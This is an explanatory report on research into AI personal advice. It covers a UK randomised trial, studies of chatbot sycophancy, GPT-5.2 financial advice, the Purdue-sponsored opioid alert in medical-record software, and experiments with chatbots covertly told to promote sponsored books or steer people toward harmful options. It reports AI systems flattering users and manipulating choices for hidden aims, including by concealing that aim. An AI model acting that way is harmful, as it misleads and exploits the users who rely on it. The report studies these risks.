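Researchers can't mark a decision to change jobs or forgive a sister right or wrong as they would a quiz answer, so they study personal advice by asking whether people followed it and how they felt afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked both questions in a randomised trial. Most participants said they had acted on a chatbot's advice, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies.

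### A 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and health, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and answered 16 questions about it. Most of them then discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

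The researchers created eight versions of the adviser by switching three instructions on or off. The first stressed safety, the second called for specific steps instead of general advice, and the third gave the model the person's questionnaire answers. A control group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Around 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

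In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot also made suggestions when it discussed hobbies with them.

The gap of 16 percentage points shows that people report acting on advice about their problems more often than on suggestions about their hobbies. It isn't strictly a measure of persuasion, because the control group received advice too. Someone whom the chatbot told to go to bed earlier may have been planning to do so anyway. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second group with similar problems but no adviser, and would have had to ask both groups about their bedtimes.

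The amount of advice may partly explain how many people followed it. If each suggestion independently has a 20% chance of being followed, someone who hears four will follow at least one 59% of the time, and someone who hears six will do so 74% of the time, even though no single suggestion is more persuasive. The personal advisers gave more advice than the hobby chatbot, and within the advice groups, people who received more advice were more likely to follow it. But participants helped shape those conversations, so the extra advice may not be the cause.

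All these rates are also self-reported. The researchers who supplied the advice were the ones asking whether it had helped, so some participants may have exaggerated to please them. Some may also have remembered their own behaviour as better than it was. If both groups exaggerated equally, the gap between them would remain. But if people felt more obliged to report progress on a health problem than on a hobby, the reported gap would be too large.

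The high adoption rate surprised Luettgau and colleagues because earlier studies often found algorithm aversion. But in experiments such as those Berger and colleagues analysed, following the advice meant giving up an answer people had already chosen. Someone who asks how to sleep better and is told to put their phone away has no earlier answer to give up. The trial therefore doesn't show that people have stopped resisting advice that contradicts them.

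### How much personal information added

The comparison between advisers with and without personal information is easier to interpret, because both discussed the same kinds of problem and gave about the same amount of advice. People followed the advice of personalised advisers 77.7% of the time and that of the others 73.6% of the time. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to eight percentage points. Neither the safety instruction nor the request for specific steps made a detectable difference.

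Commercial chatbots can remember months of conversation, so Luettgau and colleagues suggest that four points may be a lower bound. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment at Google DeepMind, gives some reason for caution. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had a profile of the user, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had neither. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its competence changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. Five days of conversation may also be too few for a memory to become useful.

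### Serious problems and harmful messages

People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately severe, but even for very severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. Software rated the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. The stakes made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% followed advice rated as high-stakes.

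Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't rely less on a chatbot when more could go wrong. Such reliance would be inappropriate if the high-stakes advice were worse, but they found no sign that it was more often harmful. Following sound advice about a serious problem is sensible, though participants gave little sign that they would follow the advice less if it became worse. Very few conversations involved decisions with the highest stakes, so the trial provides little evidence about those.

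Harmful advice was rare. A second model, trained on examples that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had graded, screened every message and had GPT-4o rewrite any it flagged. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages, they judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one such message in a single conversation. The same share of the hundreds of millions of people who use such chatbots would be a large number. The safety instruction did not lower the rate of potentially harmful messages.

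The true rate could be higher, because the review covered only what the filter had caught. The experts whose grades trained the filter also showed only slight to fair agreement with one another, and no filter can resolve disagreement among professionals about which advice is harmful.

### Why people felt no better

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up the difference had shrunk to 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. In every group, about 6–8% of people had developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a minority that the averages would miss.

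People with personalised advisers had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than people with the other advisers, but no higher than the hobby group.

One explanation is that the advice was harmless but not very useful. Twenty minutes with a chatbot may produce suggestions that most people have heard before, such as exercising more or talking to their boss. But participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so some of it was new to them.

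The follow-up may also have come too soon. Someone who starts applying for jobs in July probably won't have a better job by August, and may feel worse in the meantime. Or the questionnaires may have missed the benefit, since a person who finally has a mole checked or asks for a pay rise has gained something even if they feel no better.

The choice of control group matters at least as much, because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot. The researchers could test whether discussing a problem is better than discussing a hobby, but not whether either is better than nothing. Within the advice groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved 0.11 points more than people who had not. People in the hobby group who said they had followed the chatbot's advice gained at least as much. Perhaps doing anything new lifts people's spirits, or perhaps people who were already doing better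 found it easier to act.

If following either kind of advice really adds 0.11 points, the advice groups' average would be only about 0.02 points higher (0.16 × 0.11), because the share of people who followed advice was 16 percentage points higher in those groups. The plausible range for the difference between the groups was −0.07 to +0.04, which is too wide to distinguish that benefit from none. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that talking about one's problems does no more for general well-being than talking about hobbies, but only weak evidence that the advice was useless.

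### Advisers that take the user's side

Advice can be bad for somebody even if it breaks no professional rule, for instance when a chatbot is told one side of a quarrel and agrees with it. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers, who approved 39% of the time.

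The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that when a park has no bins, visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The models also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had found the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to give a bare verdict for one side or the other. Choosing at random would have favoured the poster about as often, so this result shows how unreliable the verdicts were, but not that they were biased towards the user.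 The comparison with human advisers is better evidence of such a bias.

When users described harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature, 47% of the chatbot replies with a clear verdict expressed approval. The typical model gave a clear verdict only about a fifth of the time.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people thought they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making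 amends or changing something about themselves.

The table shows how the approving adviser changed these ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving one.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
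| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where people knew more about what had happened than the adviser did. It appeared in participants' ratings and also in their messages to the other person, in which 75% of those with the disapproving adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the approving one. A friendlier tone did not change people's judgements, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less than one they thought a person had written.

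Whether the adviser's influence is harmful depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the approving adviser contradicted the general verdict on who was at fault. In the real disputes, nobody knew who was right, and the researchers had set the adviser's opinion before participants described what happened. So some people who had done nothing wrong may have wanted to apologise after talking to the disapproving adviser.

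The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so they can't separate the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in a test with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving adviser making people more self-critical. A chatbot that challenges people could still do them good, but removing the flattery might not be enough.

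Ibrahim and colleagues did find a downside in a longer trial. Over three weeks, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral chatbot did, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their mood was no better or worse.

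They may have started to find the people around them harder to deal with. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to get a friend or relative to understand them.

### How approval becomes flattery

People like chatbots that approve of or flatter them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the adviser again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

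People may not recognise when a chatbot is flattering them. Participants rated the approving and disapproving advisers equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. The models' responses seldom included outright statements that the user was right, and expressed approval in neutral, academic language. When someone asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the response described this as unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

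A deployer that rewards approval can therefore end up with a flattering adviser that nobody asked for. Developers commonly train a model by showing people pairs of replies and making the preferred kind more likely. In a simple version of this method,

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × (odds that users prefer flattery)^k

where k is larger the harder the developer trains for approval. Suppose a model gives flattering and candid replies equally often, and users prefer the flattering reply in 55 of 100 pairs. The odds before training are 1, and the odds that users prefer flattery are 55/45, or about 1.22. If k is 10, the odds after training are about 7.4, so 88% of replies will flatter. A mild preference among users has become a strong habit in the model.

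This process can produce bad advice without anyone wanting it to. Users rate a reply moments after reading it, before they have seen how the quarrel turns out, and the person they quarrelled with doesn't rate it at all. In the terms that Carroll and colleagues use for manipulation, the system has an incentive even though nobody has an intent. Unlike when a sponsor steers the advice, nobody chooses what the model will recommend, but the deployer still gains because people return to an adviser they like. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market alone is unlikely to correct the problem.

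Developers can reduce flattery if they choose to measure it. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These rates aren't comparable with Cheng and colleagues', because they come from real conversations and use a different definition of sycophancy. After training Claude to be less sycophantic, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6, and improvements on other subjects too.

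### Advice about money

Around half of adults in Britain and the United States say they have used AI for financial guidance. A chatbot that told them what they wanted to hear could lose them money, but *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that the advice was mostly sound when judged against the standard economic theory of saving over a lifetime. Under that theory, people should keep a reserve for bad years, hold shares through broad funds, and take less risk as they age.

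The researchers asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's lives from age 22 to 89, with pay rises, layoffs, and stock market gains and losses. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a request that a real person in a similar position had written, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

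One 25-year-old who struggled to justify spending asked how to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 encouraged the spending and suggested a separate account for fun. It also recommended an emergency fund and automatic investments. Under the full plan, the user would still save more than a quarter of their take-home pay.

A third of the actual respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice every year owned stocks, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. Most of that gain depends on following the advice for years. Following it once would raise stock ownership by only 5–10 percentage points.

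The advice was worse when circumstances changed. When a layoff cut simulated income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with ample savings. The withdrawals it recommended for retired people were too small, and almost never more than 4% of their wealth a year. It also rarely suggested rebalancing, which means selling some of whatever has risen most to bring risk back to the intended level. When the researchers wrote a fuller request that set out the person's finances and the principles to apply, the advice on spending improved but the advice on rebalancing didn't.

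Few people write such requests. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives a more typical one, from somebody who asked where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), simulated people had nearly $100,000 less at age 60 if they followed the advice given to users who had never asked AI about money, rather than the advice given to experienced users. Women's requests also led to less wealth than men's, mostly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to women. About two-thirds of that difference in shares came from what women and men wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers added "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to identical requests.

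Chatbots may flatter people about their quarrels but not about their savings partly because the questions differ. People who describe a quarrel have usually acted already and hope to hear that they were right. Someone asking where to put $50 has no decision to defend, and textbooks and personal-finance columns largely agree on the answer. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a person who had just put everything into one cryptocurrency might get a more flattering reply.

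The simulation assumes that people do exactly what the chatbot recommends, and Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. The British trial measured how often people said they followed advice, but not how good each piece of advice was. Even if three-quarters of people act on a suggestion within three weeks, far fewer may still be saving a quarter of their pay ten years later.

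People only have to act once on a recommendation to open an account or buy a fund. GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard's investment products in 7% of its replies, although hardly any of the requests had named a provider. The researchers don't suggest that anyone paid for these mentions. But a fund company that could pay for such mentions would reach people while they were deciding where to put their savings.

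## Medical-record alerts paid for by an opioid maker

Sponsors have already paid to influence the advice American doctors see, without the doctors knowing. In 2016 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid just under $1 million to Practice Fusion, a medical-record software company, for an alert about treating pain. The alert appeared in doctors' offices more than 230 million times before it went offline in spring 2019. Both companies later admitted that the payment was an illegal kickback.

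The case is unusually well documented because prosecutors obtained the companies' emails. Practice Fusion admitted the main facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The formal charges, in the department's *Information* (2020), contain further claims that have not been tested at trial.

### What doctors saw

A clinical decision alert is a message that medical-record software displays when a patient's record meets preset conditions. For example, it might suggest a vaccine when a doctor opens the file of an older patient who hasn't had it. Practice Fusion gave away its medical-record software to tens of thousands of health workers and earned part of its income by creating alerts for drug companies.

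The pain alert had three stages:

1. It asked the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to record a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

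The menu included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist, as well as "Opioid Therapy", with short-acting and extended-release opioids in brackets. Extended-release opioids enter the bloodstream slowly and work for longer. Purdue sold three of them. The menu didn't name any brand, but Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it was likely to benefit anyway.

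### How the sponsor shaped the alert

When Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, they discussed a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but didn't pursue it. By 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that could counteract this. Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5–11.3 million in extra revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The manager handling the deal told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

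The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for the alert and related work and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The money came from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage use of Purdue's products.

Purdue's marketers helped design the alert. In January 2016 its director of e-marketing asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, because he thought this would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's account manager sent back a draft that listed these drugs as a treatment option. Neither man was a doctor. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change but had no experience prescribing extended-release opioids.

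In April of that year, according to the charges, a doctor at Purdue warned that the pain questionnaire could increase the use of these drugs. The same list of concerns included "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* in the later case against Purdue alleges that this doctor changed the analysis plan so that it no longer measured the effect on Purdue's sales, but did not change the alert.

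### Where it departed from medical guidelines

Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. People at both companies who were designing the alert read the guideline but didn't build its recommendations into the alert. The alert also didn't fully follow an official measure of care quality that the contract cited.

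| What the guidance said | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain (CDC) | Listed opioids on an equal footing with the alternatives |
| Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain (CDC) | Offered them for moderate pain and for separate short-term complaints |
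| Record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain (quality measure) | Asked for a plan only if pain was chronic or repeatedly scored 4 or more |

Someone who sprained an ankle in May and strained their back in July, and rated both pains 5 out of 10, could therefore trigger a menu that included extended-release opioids.

The companies took most of the menu from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids. The article said it wasn't a guide to treating chronic pain, and it listed extended-release drugs among the risk factors for overdose. It also recommended precautions such as screening patients for addiction, which the alert left out.

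### How much prescribing changed

Practice Fusion admitted that health workers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That alone doesn't show that the alerts increased prescribing, because the alerts' later stages appeared only for patients in pain, who were more likely to get opioids anyway.

The U.S. Department of Justice went further in the charges, saying that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for extended-release opioids after an alert and that the alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. By these figures, doctors would have written most of the prescriptions without the alert. If the alerts caused 50,000 prescriptions, that is one for every 4,600 alerts. But Purdue had paid less than half a cent per alert, so even a tiny persuasive effect could be profitable.

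An independent study also found an effect. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software with about 52,000 who used other software, in the same areas and specialties. The doctors had chosen their software before the alert existed, so they couldn't have chosen it because of the alert. The table shows how many Medicare claims for long-acting opioids the average doctor generated per year. (Medicare is the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people.)

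| Doctors | Before the alert (2013–15) | While it ran (2016–18) | Afterwards (2019–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Practice Fusion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| With other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as opioid rules tightened, but more slowly among doctors with Practice Fusion. After adjusting for differences between doctors, their patients and their areas, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert led to 5.9% more claims while it ran, or about 0.8 per doctor per year. Prescriptions of short-acting opioids, which the alert wasn't designed to promote, showed no clear change.

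Across the 5,401 doctors, that comes to roughly 13,000 extra claims in three years. The sample leaves out many of Practice Fusion's users and all patients outside Medicare, so the government's figure of tens of thousands is plausible.

Doctors with Practice Fusion still had 11.6% more claims than expected in 2019–21, after the alert had disappeared. The excess was similar among doctors who had moved to a new city and so probably had mostly new patients. That makes it less likely that the excess came from addicted patients who kept asking for the drugs. Li and Zhou conclude that the alert had changed doctors' habits.

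These estimates rely on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The main result still holds if the trends would have differed moderately, but not if they would have differed a lot. The data also show which doctors had adopted the software, but not who had seen the alert or how often.

### What nobody has proved about patients

Neither criminal case established that the alert caused any particular patient's addiction or death. Prictor (2022) writes of "untold human harm" in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*. That is plausible given how dangerous these drugs are, but nobody has measured the harm. Some of the extra prescriptions may have gone to people who needed them.

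There are signs that many didn't. Li and Zhou also found in private insurance claims that spending on Purdue's products rose more in areas where more doctors had used Practice Fusion. The increase was larger for patients without a recent diagnosis of chronic pain, for whom the drugs are hardest to justify. Areas with 1% more Practice Fusion doctors also had about 0.5% more Medicare patients in treatment for opioid addiction in 2020–21. But Medicare only began covering these treatment programmes in 2020, so there are no earlier figures to compare, and Li and Zhou treat this result as a correlation.

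In December 2016, Practice Fusion presented its own data at Purdue's headquarters, showing that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Doctors may have given the drugs to the patients with the most stubborn pain, so the figures don't prove that the drugs worked worst, but they gave both companies a reason to look more closely. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the alert, but it kept running for more than two years.

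### Why trained doctors followed it

The doctors weren't necessarily experts in these drugs. More than 60% of those in Li and Zhou's sample worked in family or internal medicine, and the typical doctor had no Medicare claims for long-acting opioids in the year before the alert. The estimated effect was largest for doctors with no such claims and disappeared for those with about three. This difference may partly reflect the fact that doctors with no claims couldn't prescribe any less, but it fits the idea that experience protects people from bad advice.

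The alert also benefited from doctors' trust in the rest of the software, which warned them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, so a doctor who ignored every message would have put patients at risk. Alerts can improve care. AI Consult reduced errors in Nairobi, and AHRQ, a US government agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a randomised trial in which prompts to justify opioid prescriptions reduced the number of these prescriptions. But doctors could not tell from the screen that a drug company's marketers had helped design this alert.

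The alert showed doctors reasonable questions and then a list of treatments, each of which suited some patients. This was less likely to arouse suspicion than a message telling doctors to give OxyContin to everyone in pain. The alert was a nudge, because doctors could still choose any treatment or none, but it was also manipulation, because it presented a sales campaign as neutral medical advice.

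An individual doctor had little chance of noticing the effect, because one extra prescription a year looks like an ordinary clinical decision and no doctor could see what they would have prescribed without the alert. Public information may have helped a little. The effect that remained after the settlement was smaller in states where people searched for Practice Fusion more often, though a state's searches are only a rough guide to what its doctors knew.

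### What would differ with a language model

The alert followed fixed rules and wasn't a language model, though Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) presented the case as one about artificial intelligence. The alert couldn't answer a doctor's objections or adapt its arguments to a patient. It relied on repetition and usually changed nothing.

The fixed rules also made the bias easier to prove. Investigators could read the exact conditions that triggered the menu and compare its contents with the guidelines. A language model with a hidden instruction to favour a drug could give every doctor a different reason, and mention the drug only where it seemed to fit. To detect that, an auditor might have to compare many answers given with and without the instruction. But unlike a rule-based alert, a model might refuse the instruction, as GPT-5.2 mostly did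 when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories.

The rest of the scheme would work with either technology. A sponsor can secretly pay to influence a tool whose advice people trust because it is usually honest, and reach them just as they make a decision.

### The law that caught it

The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully take payment in return for recommending a product that a federal health programme may pay for. Prosecutors don't have to show that the recommendation was bad or that it harmed a patient. This made the case easier to bring, but the case could also end without establishing how much harm the alert had done.

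Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the pain alert. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts and about false statements made to get the software certified. Prosecutors suspended the criminal charges on condition that an independent body approve any future sponsored alerts. Practice Fusion later paid another $200,000 to resolve allegations that it had broken the agreement, according to EHRIntelligence.

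The sponsor, which the court papers had called "Pharma Co. X", was Purdue Pharma. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2020), Purdue admitted that one purpose of its payment was to increase sales of its extended-release opioids. That November it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving the payment and to two other conspiracies. The agreed penalties totaled billions of dollars, but they also covered paying doctors to prescribe its opioids and misleading the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration.

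Even with a suitable law, the authorities had trouble finding the scheme. Practice Fusion didn't disclose it even after prosecutors formally requested documents about Purdue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prictor says it is unclear how the conduct came to light, but that whistle-blowers have been crucial in similar cases. Under a related US law, whistle-blowers can receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

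The Anti-Kickback Statute wouldn't cover most consumer products, because it applies only to recommendations of things a federal health programme may pay for. A company that secretly pays a chatbot's deployer to recommend its headphones doesn't break this law. Other laws may apply, though someone would still have to discover the payment. Prictor points out that in Australia, taking a secret commission can be a crime, and that a software company could be liable for misleading customers if it told them that sponsored alerts were based entirely on medical evidence.

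## Shopping assistants and advertising in ChatGPT

Purdue Pharma had to hide its payment for the pain alert, but businesses can openly buy advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI has run these since February 2026, labelled and placed below the chatbot's answers, and promises that they don't influence the answers. That promise matters because a chatbot that argues for a sponsor's product seems to change far more choices than one that only lists the product first.

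### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant that searched the catalogue for them. The assistant ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books participants saw were sponsored, and only one group knew that the assistant would promote some of them.

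The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they suited people about as well as the others did. Someone who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
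| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures how well people could identify the promoted books afterwards. People who had noticed no bias scored zero. For everyone else, the score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

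Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, people chose them about as often as on the search page. Telling the chatbot to persuade people had a much larger effect. Without any promotion, about 80 people in 100 would have chosen an unsponsored book, and the chatbot moved about 41 of those 80 to a sponsored one.

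The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. The researchers recruited the two groups two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single round of recruitment. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of people would still choose a sponsored book after a warning.

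### How the assistants persuaded people

The persuading assistants praised sponsored books lavishly, tied them to the reader's stated tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about each. They described the other books flatly or added warnings about them. Someone who wanted a funny crime novel might read a whole paragraph on why the sponsored one was perfect for them, but learn only that another was a mystery with a slow start.

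People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant did more to play down the alternatives. Lavish praise had no such link, but almost every conversation contained it, so there was little to compare. These links don't prove that playing down the other books caused the choice, because the assistants chose their tactics during the conversation and may have used more of them with readers who already liked the sponsored book.

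Few claims contradicted the catalogue, so checking each one against it would reveal little of the bias. To notice the bias, a reader would have to know what an honest assistant would have written about the other books.

The five models showed no reliable differences. Even GPT-5.2, which mostly wouldn't promote conspiracy theories, promoted sponsored novels. Developers may train models to avoid spreading falsehoods but not to refuse sales work, which is an ordinary business request.

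Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot suspected any bias. Most of those who did could name the right books, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias. The score in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have considered a labelled promotion fair, and so reported no bias and scored zero.

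Telling the chatbot to hide its aim roughly halved its persuasive effect, from 41 percentage points above the 20% baseline to 21. The share of people who suspected bias fell only from 22.3% to 14.6%. A deployer that hid its steering this way would lose about half of the extra sponsored choices, which would be worthwhile only if getting caught would do it serious harm.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Only 30–39% of each group kept the book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

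The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, and by three points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first. It barely changed among those who had used the search page. About one in seven people in the persuading-chatbot groups who had first kept their book now gave it up.

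Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been quick to take the money. The result is evidence against the idea that the chatbot pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, but it is weaker evidence that the steering did them no harm.

People had little at stake. Most preferred a dollar to their book whether or not anyone had persuaded them, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. Someone who values a book at less than a dollar has little reason to question advice about it. People also hadn't read their book yet. The chatbot's praise may have raised their valuations as well as leading them to choose the book, so the valuations can't show whether the advice was good. People who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited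 them and no more likely to say they would read it.

The random choice of sponsors also kept the harm low, because a sponsored book was on average as good a match as any other. A company may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or wouldn't sell on its merits, and then following the advice harms the user more.

It is unclear whether a chatbot could sell someone a laptop or a pension this way. People about to spend a lot have more reason to compare prices, read reviews and ask a friend, while the participants in this experiment had agreed not to look the books up. But buyers may also be easier to influence when they know less about a product. Most people know less about laptops than about their own taste in novels, and Practice Fusion's alert seems to have influenced the least experienced prescribers most. A single 11-minute session also can't show whether people come to trust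 such an assistant more or become suspicious of it as they keep using it.

### Assistants that steer people towards bad options

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI steers people toward choices that are bad for them. They gave 233 people imaginary situations that involved either a purchase or an emotional problem, such as a conflict. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that went far beyond what the person needed, or blaming oneself for an emotional problem.

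Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant tried to help them. Another had a hidden aim that conflicted with their interests, and a third had a hidden aim and psychological tactics to draw on, such as charm and guilt.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
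| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of situation. For purchases with the helpful assistant, the paper's summary gives 35.8% instead of 28.3%, which would make the effect on purchases somewhat smaller but still large.

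The psychological tactics did not detectably increase these rates. They may have made the steering easier to spot, since 28.9% of people in the purchase scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% when the assistant had only the hidden aim. At least three-quarters of each group still found their assistant helpful. A deployer can therefore steer people without knowing any psychology, because a capable model can work out the methods when given only the aim.

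Participants didn't spend any money, so they may have been less careful than real buyers. Still, the experiment shows that people don't reject an option just because it is bad when the assistant presents it well.

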